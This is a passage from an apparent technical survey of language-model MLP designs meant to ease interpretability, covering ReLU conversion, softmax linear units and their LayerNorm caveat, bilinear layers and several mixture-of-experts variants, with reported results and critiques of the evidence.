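Researchers can also swap in ReLU after training. Mirzadeh and colleagues replaced GELU in Falcon 7B and SiLU in Llama 7B, then trained both for another 30 billion tokens, about 3 percent of the trillion that Llama originally saw. The models recovered most of their performance:

| Model | Average accuracy before | Average accuracy after | Exact zeros after |
|---|---|---|---|
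| Falcon 7B | 66.8% | 65.2% | 94% |
| Llama 7B | 68.4% | 67.1% | 62% |

ReLU may not account for the whole loss of 1.3 to 1.6 points, because further training on different text can lower scores by itself. When Mirzadeh and colleagues fine-tuned Llama with different activation functions and tested it on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, the model scored 34.7 percent with ReLU, 35.1 with SiLU and 35.9 with GELU.

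Falcon became sparser than Llama because most of its neurons' inputs were already negative, and ReLU turned them into zeros. A larger share of Llama's inputs were positive. The extra training hardly changed the overall distribution of these inputs, so one can predict how sparse a converted model will be before training it. Mirzadeh and colleagues also tried raising ReLU's threshold above zero, which gave up to 90 percent sparsity with similar performance.

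They suggest that the stable distribution may mean the network still behaves as it did before. That is weak evidence, since individual neurons could change a lot while the overall distribution stays the same. Draye and colleagues found that making attention sparse changed which heads mattered, and something similar could happen here. Without a comparison of neurons or circuits before and after the conversion, an explanation of the converted model may not apply to the original.

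### Is a ReLU model easier to interpret?

Few studies have directly tested whether ReLU makes a model easier to analyze. The studies above measured loss, task scores, sparsity and speed, but none compared ReLU and SwiGLU models by circuit size or by how well people or language models could explain the neurons. Cetin and colleagues come closest when they describe sparsity as a way to see what a model is doing. They found that fragments of web addresses activated few neurons, while words like "Vermont" and "formaldehyde" activated many. These counts show how much of a layer the model uses for a word, but not what any neuron represents.

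The case for ReLU therefore depends mostly on the argument from exact zeros. That argument is sound, but ReLU still leaves far too many active neurons to study by hand. Cetin and colleagues' ReLU model without the penalty has 911 active neurons in each of 28 layers, or about 25,500 for every token, which is a sixth of the total.

Having fewer active neurons also doesn't mean each one is easier to interpret, since a neuron that is inactive on 95 percent of tokens can still respond to several unrelated features on the other 5 percent. ReLU may make superposition easier, because it sets negative interference between overlapping features to zero, as in the earlier example of three features in two dimensions. Discouraging superposition requires a different kind of activation function, such as softmax linear units. If neurons in ordinary models already give sparse circuits, as some researchers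 have found, switching to ReLU may not help much.

Testing whether ReLU neurons are easier to explain would take fairly little work, because Zhang and colleagues have published their 1.3-billion-parameter models with ReLU, squared ReLU, ReGLU and SwiGLU. The models were trained on the same data and differ in little besides the activation function. Researchers could label a random sample of neurons from each model and check the labels against all of the neurons' activations, not just the strongest. If the ReLU neurons were no easier to explain, the remaining reasons to choose ReLU would be exact attribution and efficiency.

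## Softmax linear units

The softmax linear unit, or SoLU, is an activation function meant to discourage superposition in the MLP, so that more neurons each represent a single feature. Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced it in 2022 and tested it in models with up to 50 billion parameters. At first SoLU made models much worse. Adding an extra LayerNorm restored nearly all of the lost performance, but it may also have let superposition return where it is harder to detect.

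### How SoLU favours single neurons

GELU multiplies each neuron's input by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on that input alone. SoLU multiplies it by a softmax weight instead, which depends on every neuron in the layer:

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i\cdot\frac{\exp(x_i)}{\sum_j\exp(x_j)}$$

Three examples with four neurons show the difference:

| Input | After GELU | After SoLU |
|---|---|---|
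| (4, 1, 4, 1) | (4.00, 0.84, 4.00, 0.84) | (1.91, 0.02, 1.91, 0.02) |
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (4.00, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | (0.84, 0.84, 0.84, 0.84) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) |

For the input (4, 1, 4, 1), SoLU roughly halves the large values but divides the small ones by 42. A feature that activates one neuron strongly, as in (4, 0, 0, 0), stays almost unchanged, while one spread evenly over four neurons shrinks to a quarter of its size.

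The contrast is partly because (4, 0, 0, 0) is a longer vector than (1, 1, 1, 1). But SoLU keeps 71 percent of (2, 0, 0, 0) and only 25 percent of (1, 1, 1, 1), though these two vectors have the same length. A feature therefore affects the output more if it has a neuron to itself, which creates an incentive during training to give features their own neurons.

### The cost, before and after the repair

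On its own, SoLU made neurons look much more interpretable, but the models performed like standard models 30 to 50 percent smaller, so matching a standard model would require one 1.4 to 2 times as large. The performance loss was greater in larger models. This is roughly what one would expect if superposition improves performance and SoLU prevents it.

Elhage and colleagues wanted a replacement that cost almost nothing, because they doubted that companies would pay for a more expensive one. They found that they could recover the lost performance by applying an extra LayerNorm to the output of SoLU:

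$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=W_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{LN}\big(\mathrm{SoLU}(W_{\text{in}}x+b_{\text{in}})\big)+b_{\text{out}}$$

*Softmax Linear Units* compares this version with a standard model at a range of sizes, from one layer to 64 layers, each about four times as large as the last. At every size, a standard model would need between 0.95 and 1.05 times as many parameters as the SoLU model to reach the same loss, and at 50 billion parameters it would need 1.01 times as many. In most cases the losses differed by no more than 0.01 nats, which is small enough to be noise.

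Performance was also similar overall on seven sets of tasks. SoLU models seemed better at arithmetic and worse at TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. A difference on one test out of seven is weak evidence that SoLU leaves less room for rarely used facts, though that could explain the lower trivia score.

The result is more convincing because Elhage and colleagues used the standard model's settings for both versions, and because SoLU slowed training by less than 1 percent. They didn't tune SoLU at all, and tuning could only have helped it.

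The standard model in the comparison used GELU, so the result doesn't show that SoLU would match a current model with SwiGLU.

### Rating 660 neurons

Three of the researchers rated neurons from models of five sizes to measure the gain in analyzability. For each neuron, a rater spent one or two minutes looking at about 20 passages that activated it strongly. The rater marked the neuron interpretable if a single rule, such as "any phrase relating to music", explained at least 80 percent of its strongest activations. The raters saw 60 neurons from each model in random order and didn't know which model a neuron came from.

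In the models with up to 40 layers, the raters found about 35 percent of neurons interpretable in the standard versions and about 60 percent in the SoLU versions. These figures cover 240 neurons of each kind across four model sizes, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The gain was much smaller in the 64-layer model, where the share rose from 33 to 42 percent (from 20 to 25 of 60 neurons), which could easily be chance. SoLU still had a strong effect at 12 billion parameters, so the benefit faded somewhere between 12 and 50 billion.

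Elhage and colleagues didn't know why. They suggested that SoLU might have less effect in very deep models, or that neurons in larger models might represent more sophisticated concepts, which a rater can't recognize in two minutes. The first explanation fits the numbers better, because under the second the standard model's share should have fallen too, and it stayed at about a third. The first would also be a bigger problem for SoLU, because many current models are at least that large.

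A 16-layer model trained with the extra LayerNorm but without SoLU scored about halfway between the other two, so LayerNorm alone may account for half of the gain. But with only 60 neurons, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way, and the true share could be anywhere from almost none to almost all.

Elhage and colleagues also explored the SoLU models informally, and their findings are probably the best argument for SoLU. In a one-layer model, they identified a neuron that was active on base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. They could check this label against the neuron's effect on the output scores, which is the only effect a neuron has in such a small model. The neuron made random mixed-case strings more likely and common English words less likely, which fits the label.

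In larger models, the researchers found three early neurons that responded to the word "die", one each for German, Dutch and Afrikaans, and a middle-layer neuron that responded to numbers only when they counted people. Some late neurons helped spell out words. One was active on "st" and made "rag" more likely as the next token, as in "stragglers". They had previously made almost no progress in understanding early MLP layers in standard models, despite a lot of effort.

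### Why the extra LayerNorm is suspect

The raters looked at each neuron's activation before the extra LayerNorm, but the rest of the model receives only the values after this LayerNorm, which cancels part of SoLU's effect.

Let $Z$ be the sum of the exponentials in the softmax. SoLU then multiplies each input by its exponential and divides the whole vector by $Z$. Dividing a vector by a positive number divides its mean and its standard deviation by the same number. If $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of $x\odot\exp(x)$, and one leaves out LayerNorm's learned parameters and its tiny constant, then

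$$\mathrm{LN}(\mathrm{SoLU}(x))=\frac{x\odot\exp(x)/Z-\mu/Z}{\sigma/Z}=\frac{x\odot\exp(x)-\mu}{\sigma}=\mathrm{LN}(x\odot\exp(x))$$

The softmax denominator therefore changes the activations that a researcher sees but has no effect on the model's predictions. One could train a model with the simpler function $x\exp(x)$, switch to SoLU afterwards, and get the same outputs.

The exponential still makes large values dominate small ones on the same token. What disappears is the penalty on tokens where every value is small, because LayerNorm scales all vectors to the same length. For example, suppose one feature has the first neuron to itself and another is spread over the third and fourth neurons:

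| Active features | Input | After SoLU | After LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-neuron feature | (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) |
| Spread-out feature | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0.37, 0.37) | (−1, −1, 1, 1) |
| Both | (4, 0, 1, 1) | (3.58, 0, 0.04, 0.04) | (1.73, −0.60, −0.57, −0.57) |

When only the spread-out feature is active, SoLU reduces it to 0.37, but LayerNorm scales it back up, leaving the third and fourth neurons 2 above the others. When both features are active, the third and fourth neurons are only 0.03 above the second, so the spread-out feature almost disappears.

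Elhage and colleagues suspect that their models contain two tiers of features. Features with their own neurons dominate whenever they are active. The others share neurons and mainly affect the output on tokens where no single-neuron feature is active. A researcher who looks at activations before LayerNorm would see this second tier only as faint activity that seems safe to ignore.

### Evidence for hidden features

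To test this idea, Elhage and colleagues collected text that activated neurons weakly as well as strongly, and compared the activations before and after LayerNorm. Neurons that had seemed interpretable responded to much more unrelated text after LayerNorm, especially at low activation levels.

One of the researchers then looked more closely at a single neuron that responded to "left" and "right", particularly when they described parts of the body. The researcher sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted this description, and again found far more unrelated text among the weak activations after LayerNorm. The sorting was informal and unblinded, but the effect was large enough that the team believed it was real.

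The recovery in performance is also evidence for superposition, because the models improved once they could use it again. Elhage and colleagues call this evidence circumstantial, and LayerNorm may have improved performance for another reason. They originally added it to keep activations at a suitable size for training. In a layer with 3,072 neurons, if one neuron's input is 4 and the rest are 0, SoLU reduces the 4 to 0.07. Outputs that small may make training harder, and LayerNorm would fix that whether or not it also restored superposition. Training a model with a fixed scaling factor in place of LayerNorm would help distinguish the two explanations.

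In *Preliminary Steps Toward Investigating the “Smearing” Hypothesis for Layer Normalizing*, Bagiński, Xiang and colleagues (2023) looked for hidden features in a one-layer SoLU model and found no compelling evidence of them. They searched for neurons with weak activations before LayerNorm but a large effect on the loss after it. They also checked whether LayerNorm scaled up activations more on tokens where the MLP mattered but no single neuron stood out. The null result is only weak evidence against hidden features, because they did the work quickly at a hackathon and warn that they didn't check it carefully.

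### Doubts about the ratings

Elhage and colleagues later added a caveat about the ratings to their paper. They had hoped that a neuron with one meaning when strongly active would usually have one meaning overall, but further experiments made them less confident of this, at least for models designed to make strong activations clean. They now think that rating top examples is probably a poor guide for designing models whose neurons each have one meaning.

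SoLU can mislead raters because it shrinks weak activations before they see them. One rater, who was less willing than the other two to overlook weak activations, judged about 20 percent of standard neurons and 60 percent of SoLU neurons to be interpretable. The other two judged about 40 percent of standard neurons and 60 percent of SoLU neurons to be interpretable. A rater who pays attention to weak activations is the most likely to be misled when SoLU makes them fainter, so the first rater's larger gap may not mean that SoLU does better under a stricter standard.

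Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used a better method in *Towards Monosemanticity*. They divided each neuron's activation range into 11 equal intervals, sampled text from each, and rated each interval separately. In an ordinary one-layer ReLU model, the median neuron scored zero, which means that the rater couldn't form a hypothesis about what it represented.

Repeating this test on SoLU neurons, before and after LayerNorm, would show how much of the original gain was real. It wouldn't require training new models, because the software library that Bagiński and colleagues used includes matching SoLU and GELU models with one to four layers.

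### Can interpretability be free?

Some critics thought that the lack of any cost was itself suspicious. The blog post *Interpretability isn’t Free* makes an argument of this kind, which one can set out as follows:

1. Training pushes a model to make the most of every neuron it has.
2. If the superposition hypothesis is true, the best use of those neurons is to represent more concepts than there are neurons.
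3. A model that does this can't give every neuron a single meaning.
4. A model of the same size in which every neuron has a single meaning must therefore leave out some useful concepts, and will perform worse.

If the argument is right, a supposedly interpretable model that performs as well as a standard one of the same size must still have its extra concepts somewhere. Making the model larger wouldn't help. According to the post, the number of useful concepts is unlimited, because each finer distinction reduces the loss a little more. The post's author isn't confident in these conclusions and calls the argument simple and informal.

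The post also quotes a comment by the writer Gwern, who thinks a model that only appears interpretable is more dangerous than one that plainly isn't. Gwern worries that methods like SoLU may reward a model for looking simple while doing its main computation elsewhere. He compares this to CycleGAN, a network for converting images from one style to another, which learned to hide information in its output. The way researchers choose methods could have a similar effect, because they prefer methods that score well on interpretability and reduce performance little, and a method that hides complexity from the raters would meet both criteria.

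A commenter on the post replied that making a model more interpretable might sometimes not reduce its performance. Encouraging a clearer structure could help training escape a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves. Modules with clear interfaces might also help the parts of a model work together.

The argument is weaker against a partial gain in interpretability like SoLU's than against claims of complete interpretability, because some polysemantic neurons may not come from superposition, and reducing superposition a little may raise the loss only slightly. Equal loss is therefore a reason to look for hidden features, but it doesn't prove that they exist. The case against SoLU rests mainly on the effect of LayerNorm and the examples of weak activations.

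Models that perform similarly can also work differently internally. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes experiments that joined the early layers of one model to the later layers of another through a trained linear layer. Joining a SoLU model to a GELU model raised the loss more than joining two GELU models, especially when the early layers came from the SoLU model. Ordinary task scores didn't easily reveal these differences.

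Elhage and colleagues accept that SoLU may make some features harder to find, but they consider it a net gain because they could understand many more features than before, including some in the first MLP layer, where they had been unable to make progress. They think the main danger is a false sense of having understood everything.

SoLU's usefulness depends on what the analyst wants to know. It helps with finding out how a model represents German words or counts of people, but not with showing that a model doesn't represent something, since that feature could be among the weak activations. For that purpose, a SoLU model may be worse than a standard one, because it makes weak activations easier to overlook.

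### What happened to SoLU

Anthropic's researchers later gave up trying to prevent polysemantic neurons by changing the architecture. Bricken and colleagues report that they tried several ways of making activations sparse during training, and even trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. Those models had no superposition, but many of their neurons still responded to several unrelated features.

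They explain this with a model that has a single on-off neuron. Each input contains exactly one of four equally likely features, A, B, C or D, and each feature determines the next token. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise spreads its probability evenly over three tokens, so its loss is $\tfrac34\ln 3$, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and its loss is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that responds to two features, even though a single neuron can't have superposition.

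Bricken and colleagues concluded that no change of architecture could give every neuron in a language model a single meaning. Like *Interpretability isn't Free*, their example depends on having more features than neurons. With three neurons, the model could use one each for A, B and C, represent D by leaving all three inactive, and predict perfectly. The example also doesn't rule out partial improvements, but it shows that removing superposition is not enough, which undermines the main reason for designing SoLU. The researchers turned to sparse autoencoders instead.

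Since then, SoLU has mostly been a research tool. *Neuron to Graph* (2023) presents a method that diagrams the token sequences that activate each neuron, and tests it on a six-layer SoLU model. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) lists the method's reliance on SoLU as a limitation, because few models use SoLU. *Exploring Superposition and Interference in State-of-the-Art Low-Parameter Vision Models* (2025) proposes adding SoLU to small image-recognition networks.

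The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes from SoLU that constraining one part of a model may not remove the incentive for superposition. It therefore suggests constraining the whole network, for example by forcing most of its weights to zero.

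## Bilinear layers and very small experts in place of the MLP

SoLU changed the activation function to try to make individual neurons easier to interpret. Other designs change more of the MLP so that analysts can work out more of what it computes by examining its weights. One removes the activation function and instead multiplies two linear transformations of the input. Another divides the MLP into many small experts and runs only a few of them on each token.

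### How a bilinear layer computes

A bilinear layer is a SwiGLU layer without the SiLU. Each neuron reads the input twice and multiplies the two readings:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=P\big[(Wx)\odot(Vx)\big]$$

$W$ and $V$ hold the input weights and $P$ the output weights. This may not look easier to analyze than SwiGLU, since every neuron still has two readings. But multiplication is now the only nonlinear step, so one can expand the layer into products of pairs of inputs. Output $k$ becomes

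$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)_k=\sum_{i,j}b_{kij}\,x_ix_j,\qquad b_{kij}=\sum_a p_{ka}\,w_{ai}\,v_{aj}$$

where $a$ runs over the neurons. The numbers $b_{kij}$ form a third-order tensor, which is a table with three indices instead of a matrix's two. Each entry is the effect of one pair of inputs on one output.

An analyst usually wants to explain one direction $u$ in the output, such as the direction that raises the score of a certain word. Adding up the tensor's slices in the proportions $u_k$ gives a single matrix $Q$, and the output along $u$ is $x^\top Qx$. Since $x_ix_j$ equals $x_jx_i$, one can average each entry of $Q$ with its mirror image without changing the output, which makes $Q$ symmetric. A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors $e_i$ with real eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, so

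$$x^\top Qx=\sum_i\lambda_i\,(e_i\cdot x)^2$$

In a layer as wide as GPT-2 Small's, this replaces 295,296 pairs of inputs with at most 768 squared terms that don't interact.

For example, suppose $x_1$ represents negation and $x_2$ represents sentiment. Neuron A multiplies $x_1+x_2$ by $x_1$, neuron B multiplies $x_1-x_2$ by $x_1$, and the output is half of A minus half of B. The symmetric matrices are

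$$Q_A=\begin{pmatrix}1&\tfrac12\\ \tfrac12&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad Q_B=\begin{pmatrix}1&-\tfrac12\\ -\tfrac12&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad Q=\tfrac12Q_A-\tfrac12Q_B=\begin{pmatrix}0&\tfrac12\\ \tfrac12&0\end{pmatrix}$$

$Q$ has the eigenvector $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ with eigenvalue ½ and the eigenvector $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ with eigenvalue −½. The output is therefore

$$\tfrac14(x_1+x_2)^2-\tfrac14(x_1-x_2)^2=x_1x_2$$

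If the inputs are 2 and 3, the two terms are 6.25 and −0.25, which sum to 6. If they are 2 and 0, the terms are 1 and −1, which cancel. The layer responds only when negation and sentiment are both present. This would be hard to guess from either neuron alone, because both have an activation of 4 in the second case, where only $x_1$ is active. The formula holds for every input, unlike the linear formulas for a ReLU layer.

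### What the eigenvectors show

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, first tried this on small image classifiers with one bilinear layer. In a model that recognized handwritten digits, the most important eigenvectors looked like pen strokes typical of each digit, and keeping only a handful per digit preserved almost all of the accuracy. Models from separate training runs had similar top eigenvectors, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9.

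Pearce and colleagues also tried a puzzle with a known answer, in which a classifier labels an image "true" if it resembles a secret target image or that image's negative. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue was a picture of the target. Earlier solutions had required hints and access to the data. They needed only the weights, but they had to train a bilinear version of the classifier because their method doesn't work on the original.

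Language models are harder to analyze because an analyst doesn't know in advance which output directions of a middle layer matter. Pearce and colleagues took these directions from sparse autoencoders, so the analysis still depended on a post-hoc tool and its training data. In a six-layer model trained on children's stories, they found a negation circuit. It makes words like "good" more likely when the current word is a negation such as "not" and the model would otherwise favour words like "bad". Its matrix has one large positive eigenvalue (0.62) and one large negative eigenvalue (−0.66), much like the matrix in the example above.

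They chose this circuit because it was clear, but the approximation is still rough. The two main eigenvectors predict the feature's activation with a correlation of 0.66 overall and 0.76 when the feature is active. Even the higher correlation leaves about 42 percent of the variance unexplained.

Across many features in models with up to 335 million parameters, most correlations were above 0.75 when only two eigenvectors were used. But the result depends heavily on the autoencoder. In one experiment, training it 16 times as long raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, while its reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. The simple structure may therefore come partly from the kind of features that an autoencoder finds late in training. Pearce and colleagues also warn that an eigenvector can have several meanings, especially when many eigenvalues are large, because eigenvectors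 must be perpendicular even when the features are not.

### What a bilinear MLP costs

Shazeer's experiments had already suggested that the activation function matters less than the gate. Pearce and colleagues compared three kinds of gated layer in models with about 30 million parameters, again trained on children's stories:

| Comparison | Bilinear | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss after the same amount of data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
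| Loss after the same training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

SwiGLU needed 6 percent less data to reach the bilinear model's loss. With equal training time, the difference almost disappeared because the bilinear model ran faster, but the researchers note that better-optimized code could change this. The refitted Chinchilla curve can't be used to convert these gaps into compute, because children's stories are so predictable that every loss here is below the curve's minimum of 1.82.

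*Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) describes the need to train from scratch as the main practical obstacle, because most released models use gated layers with an activation function. But Pearce and colleagues found a way to convert such a model. SiLU is the function $z\cdot\mathrm{sigmoid}(\beta z)$ with $\beta=1$. At $\beta=0$ the sigmoid is always ½, so the function is linear and the layer is bilinear.

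They lowered $\beta$ gradually from 1 to 0 in the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama over 120 million tokens, then trained it on 280 million more. Its final loss was about 0.05 nats higher than that of a copy that kept its SiLU and had the same extra training. The gap was still shrinking when training ended, and the conversion used about 0.01 percent as many tokens as the original training. At a loss of 2.5, a gap of 0.05 nats would be equivalent to about a 1.5-fold difference in compute, so it isn't trivial. They tried only one schedule and expect a better one to reduce the gap.

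### Replacing attention with multiplication too

The same idea extends to attention. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) describes a transformer that replaces each softmax attention pattern with the product of two linear ones. The attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$ is $(q_i\cdot k_j)(q'_i\cdot k'_j)$, where $q'$ and $k'$ come from a second pair of query and key matrices. Each factor is quadratic in the residual stream, and the head multiplies their product by a value that is linear in it, so the head's output is a polynomial of degree 5.

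A model with only bilinear attention and bilinear MLPs is one large polynomial, which an analyst could in principle study as a whole. This requires removing normalization, because dividing by the size of a vector isn't a polynomial operation. But the polynomial's degree grows tenfold with every block and reaches a trillion after 12, so the corresponding tensor would be far too large to write out. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* uses a much more compact form from which one can still compute some properties of the whole network, such as its similarity to another network.

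According to the paper, fully bilinear transformers perform about as well as standard ones on language tasks. It cites four earlier works as support. One of them, by Pearce and colleagues, replaced only the MLP, so the evidence is stronger for bilinear MLPs than for fully bilinear transformers.

### How a router chooses experts

A mixture-of-experts layer contains many small networks, each with its own weights, and a router that decides which of them to run. The router multiplies the input by a matrix $R$ to get a score $s_e$ for each expert, keeps the set $A$ of the $k$ highest scores, and turns those into weights with a softmax:

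$$s=Rx,\qquad g_e=\frac{\exp(s_e)}{\sum_{j\in A}\exp(s_j)},\qquad \mathrm{MLP}(x)=\sum_{e\in A}g_e\,f_e(x)$$

Here $f_e$ is expert $e$. Companies use such layers mainly because they add parameters without adding much computation. An analyst can treat the layer as one very wide MLP in which every neuron outside the chosen experts contributes exactly zero. The router zeroes out whole experts at a time, whatever the activation function.

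### Experts made of one linear neuron

Schug took this to an extreme in sgatlin, short for sparsely gated linear neurons. Each expert is a single neuron with no activation function. A layer has 16 channels with separate pools of neurons, and the router picks eight neurons from each:

$$\mathrm{sgatlin}(x)=\sum_{c=1}^{16}\;\sum_{i\in A_c}g_{ci}\,(w^{\text{in}}_{ci}\cdot x)\,w^{\text{out}}_{ci}$$

By Schug's sizing rule, a model with 1.2 billion parameters has 92,416 neurons in each layer, of which 128 are active on any token. Scoring every neuron separately would take a lot of computation, so the router uses product keys. For each channel's 5,776 neurons, it computes two lists of 76 scores. Each neuron corresponds to one entry from each list, and its score is the sum of those two entries.

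Once the gates $g_{ci}$ are fixed, the layer is linear and equivalent to a single matrix. If the attention weights and the normalization are fixed too, the same is true of the whole model up to the final softmax. But fixing the gates ignores how they depend on the input. Schug doesn't apply a softmax to them, so each gate is itself a linear function of the input, and an active neuron multiplies two such functions, just as a bilinear neuron does. One can therefore think of sgatlin as a very wide bilinear layer that uses only a few neurons at a time.

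This may help explain why sgatlin doesn't need an activation function. In the largest compute-matched test, at $6\times10^{18}$ operations, its perplexity was 18.2. Adding an activation function to the neurons raised this to 20.6 with Swish, 20.8 with GELU and 21.1 with ReLU. These models would need roughly twice the compute to match sgatlin, based on the refitted Chinchilla curve. Replacing sgatlin's router with that of PEER, an earlier design with single-neuron experts, made little difference (18.3).

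At all four of Schug's compute budgets, sgatlin outperformed GELU and SwiGLU and was competitive with an ordinary expert layer and PEER. If anything, the comparison was unfair to sgatlin, because Schug chose the learning rate and other training settings to suit a SwiGLU model.

But even the largest budget is small, about enough to train a standard model with 220 million parameters on 20 tokens per parameter. The comparison also leaves out memory and training time. Current chips are best at large dense matrix multiplications, so an sgatlin model could match a standard one by this measure and still take much longer to train.

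Schug analyzed only the small model trained on children's stories. Schug recorded the gates for many tokens, then found the ones whose gates were most similar to those of tokens in a new story. For "dog", the closest matches included "bunny", "kitten" and "mouse", and for the dog's name, Max, they were mostly other names. The matches for "wore" had no obvious connection.

Schug then took pairs of prompts such as "The turtle was" and replaced the gates in one with those from the other. This moderately shifted the model's choice of adjective, and the shift was larger when Schug swapped the gates at the noun than at the last word. The gates therefore carry some of the model's knowledge about turtles. But Schug didn't run the same tests on a standard MLP, whose activations might also be similar for related words. The tests also don't show what any single neuron does.

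### A chess test of several designs

Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, compared many kinds of MLP on chess, where a program can check what a neuron detects. They trained eight-layer models, all with the same number of active parameters, on written records of games. For each fact about the board, they found the neuron that detected it best. Coverage is the average F1 score of these neurons, where F1 combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect detector. Reconstruction measures how well the neurons together recover the board position.

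| MLP | Coverage | Reconstruction | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoE-X | 0.428 | 0.840 | 0.211 |
| Switch Transformer | 0.424 | 0.734 | 0.212 |
| GELU | 0.356 | 0.608 | 0.213 |
| PEER | 0.323 | 0.426 | 0.214 |
| ReLU | 0.312 | 0.581 | 0.215 |
| Monet (better of two versions) | 0.312 | 0.528 | 0.210 |
| SoLU | 0.306 | 0.343 | 0.216 |
| GEGLU | 0.255 | 0.394 | 0.209 |

Yang and colleagues' own design, MoE-X, runs two of eight experts on each token, like their Switch Transformer, but its experts use ReLU and its router tends to pick those likely to have the fewest active neurons. The router estimates this number from the average and spread of each expert's weights, without running the expert. Most of the gain in reconstruction came from ReLU, which raised the score from 0.734 to 0.829, while the new router added 0.011.

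ReLU and SoLU did worse than GELU when they replaced it in a standard MLP, which is evidence that exact zeros or clearer strong activations are not enough by themselves. But the results cover only one small chess model of each kind, and MoE-X had the advantage of starting from a trained dense model's weights. The results are also weak evidence about bilinear layers. Yang and colleagues treat GEGLU as bilinear, but it has an activation function. Their test also scores single neurons, while Pearce and colleagues analyze eigenvectors.

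Monet's results are the most surprising, because Park and colleagues designed it in 2024 to give each expert one meaning. Monet had a slightly lower loss than the GELU model but was worse on both measures of analyzability. Yang and colleagues suspect that the product keys are the cause, because experts that share an entry in one of the two lists can't get fully independent scores. Schug's router has the same property, and in sgatlin, neurons that share an entry do tend to be active together.

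Yang and colleagues also trained MoE-X on ordinary web text in two sizes. On one test set, the smaller model had a perplexity of 19.4 and the larger 14.8, compared with 18.4 and 15.4 for ordinary expert models of the same sizes. Neither design was consistently better across four test sets, so making the experts more analyzable seems to have done little harm to performance. Both designs did better than GPT-2 models trained on the same text (22.8 and 17.2), but had about 50 percent more active parameters.

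The MoE-X paper measured the gain by automatically labelling 1,000 neurons and testing the descriptions on weak as well as strong activations. The smaller MoE-X did as well as a sparse autoencoder on GPT-2 Small, and the larger one did better. The larger model's result is less informative because it had about three times as many active parameters as the smaller one, while both were compared with the same autoencoder.

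### Replacing the MLPs of a finished model

Mixture of Decoders adds experts to a model that someone has already trained. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, trained a new layer to imitate each MLP they replaced. It keeps a dense hidden layer like the original's and multiplies its output, coordinate by coordinate, by a weighted sum of expert vectors:

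$$\mathrm{MxD}(x)=\Big(\sum_{n\in A}a_n c_n\Big)\odot(Dz)$$

Here $z$ is the vector of dense neurons, $D$ is their output matrix, $c_n$ is expert $n$'s vector, and $a_n$ is that expert's weight. Each expert therefore acts as a full output matrix, a rescaled version of $D$, but needs only one number per output coordinate. This makes it practical to use very large numbers of experts, such as 21,490 per layer for GPT-2 Small and 86,015 for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters.

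The usual alternative is a transcoder, a wide MLP with few active neurons that also imitates the original MLP. With the same number of parameters, Mixture of Decoders preserved the original model's loss better than transcoders in all four models Oldfield and colleagues tried, and its advantage was greatest when few units were active. With 32 active experts, Mixture of Decoders was about as good as transcoders at detecting known topics and steering a model's output.

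However, the new layer for GPT-2 Small has 37.7 million parameters, eight times as many as the original MLP. Much of its computation also remains unexplained. Every expert acts on all of the dense neurons in $z$, which may be just as polysemantic as before. An analyst can learn from a label like "sports news" when an expert is active, but not how it computes its output. Mixture of Decoders may imitate the original MLP so well because it keeps much of the dense computation that a transcoder has to replace.

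### Giving each expert its own place to write

In an ordinary expert layer, all of the chosen experts add their outputs to the same coordinates, so their contributions can overlap even if each expert is specialized. Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Wide Experts*, prevented this by letting each expert write to only one coordinate. Their layers have 768 experts with eight neurons each, and 38 are active on each token. They trained two 19-layer models of each type on 10 billion tokens of scientific text and computer code:

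| Model | Loss | Specificity of output coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Dense MLP | 2.452 | 0.375 |
| Ordinary experts | 2.220 | 0.268 |
| Experts with separate coordinates | 2.417 | 0.523 |

Specificity measures how much better a description fits passages that strongly activate its own coordinate than passages that strongly activate another. It is 0 if there is no difference and 1 if the description fits perfectly. A sparse autoencoder on the dense model scored 0.489, so the new design did about as well without a sparse autoencoder.

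The design appears to be no less capable than the dense model. But it uses a router and 2.6 times as many parameters, so ordinary experts are the fairer comparison. Their loss was almost 0.2 nats lower with only 3 percent more computation. On the refitted Chinchilla curve, closing that gap would take about nine times the compute. The true figure could be much lower, since half of the text was code, which the curve doesn't describe. The disadvantage is still large for anyone who would otherwise use ordinary experts.

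The scores cover only strong activations in one model of each type, so the gain is also narrower than it appears. In one example, Mankash and colleagues found four coordinates that help the model complete "A right angle is 90" with "degrees". Setting all four to zero lowered the probability of "degrees" only from 0.715 to 0.670, so most of the computation must happen outside those coordinates.

### Is each expert about one thing?

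*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) argues that ordinary experts are already specialized enough to analyze directly. Herbst, Wermter and Lee trained sparse probes for 58 concepts on 12 models. A single neuron from an expert usually detected a concept better than one from a dense MLP, and the difference was larger in models that run a smaller share of their experts. OLMoE, which has about 1 billion active parameters, did better than a 7-billion-parameter dense model from the same family.

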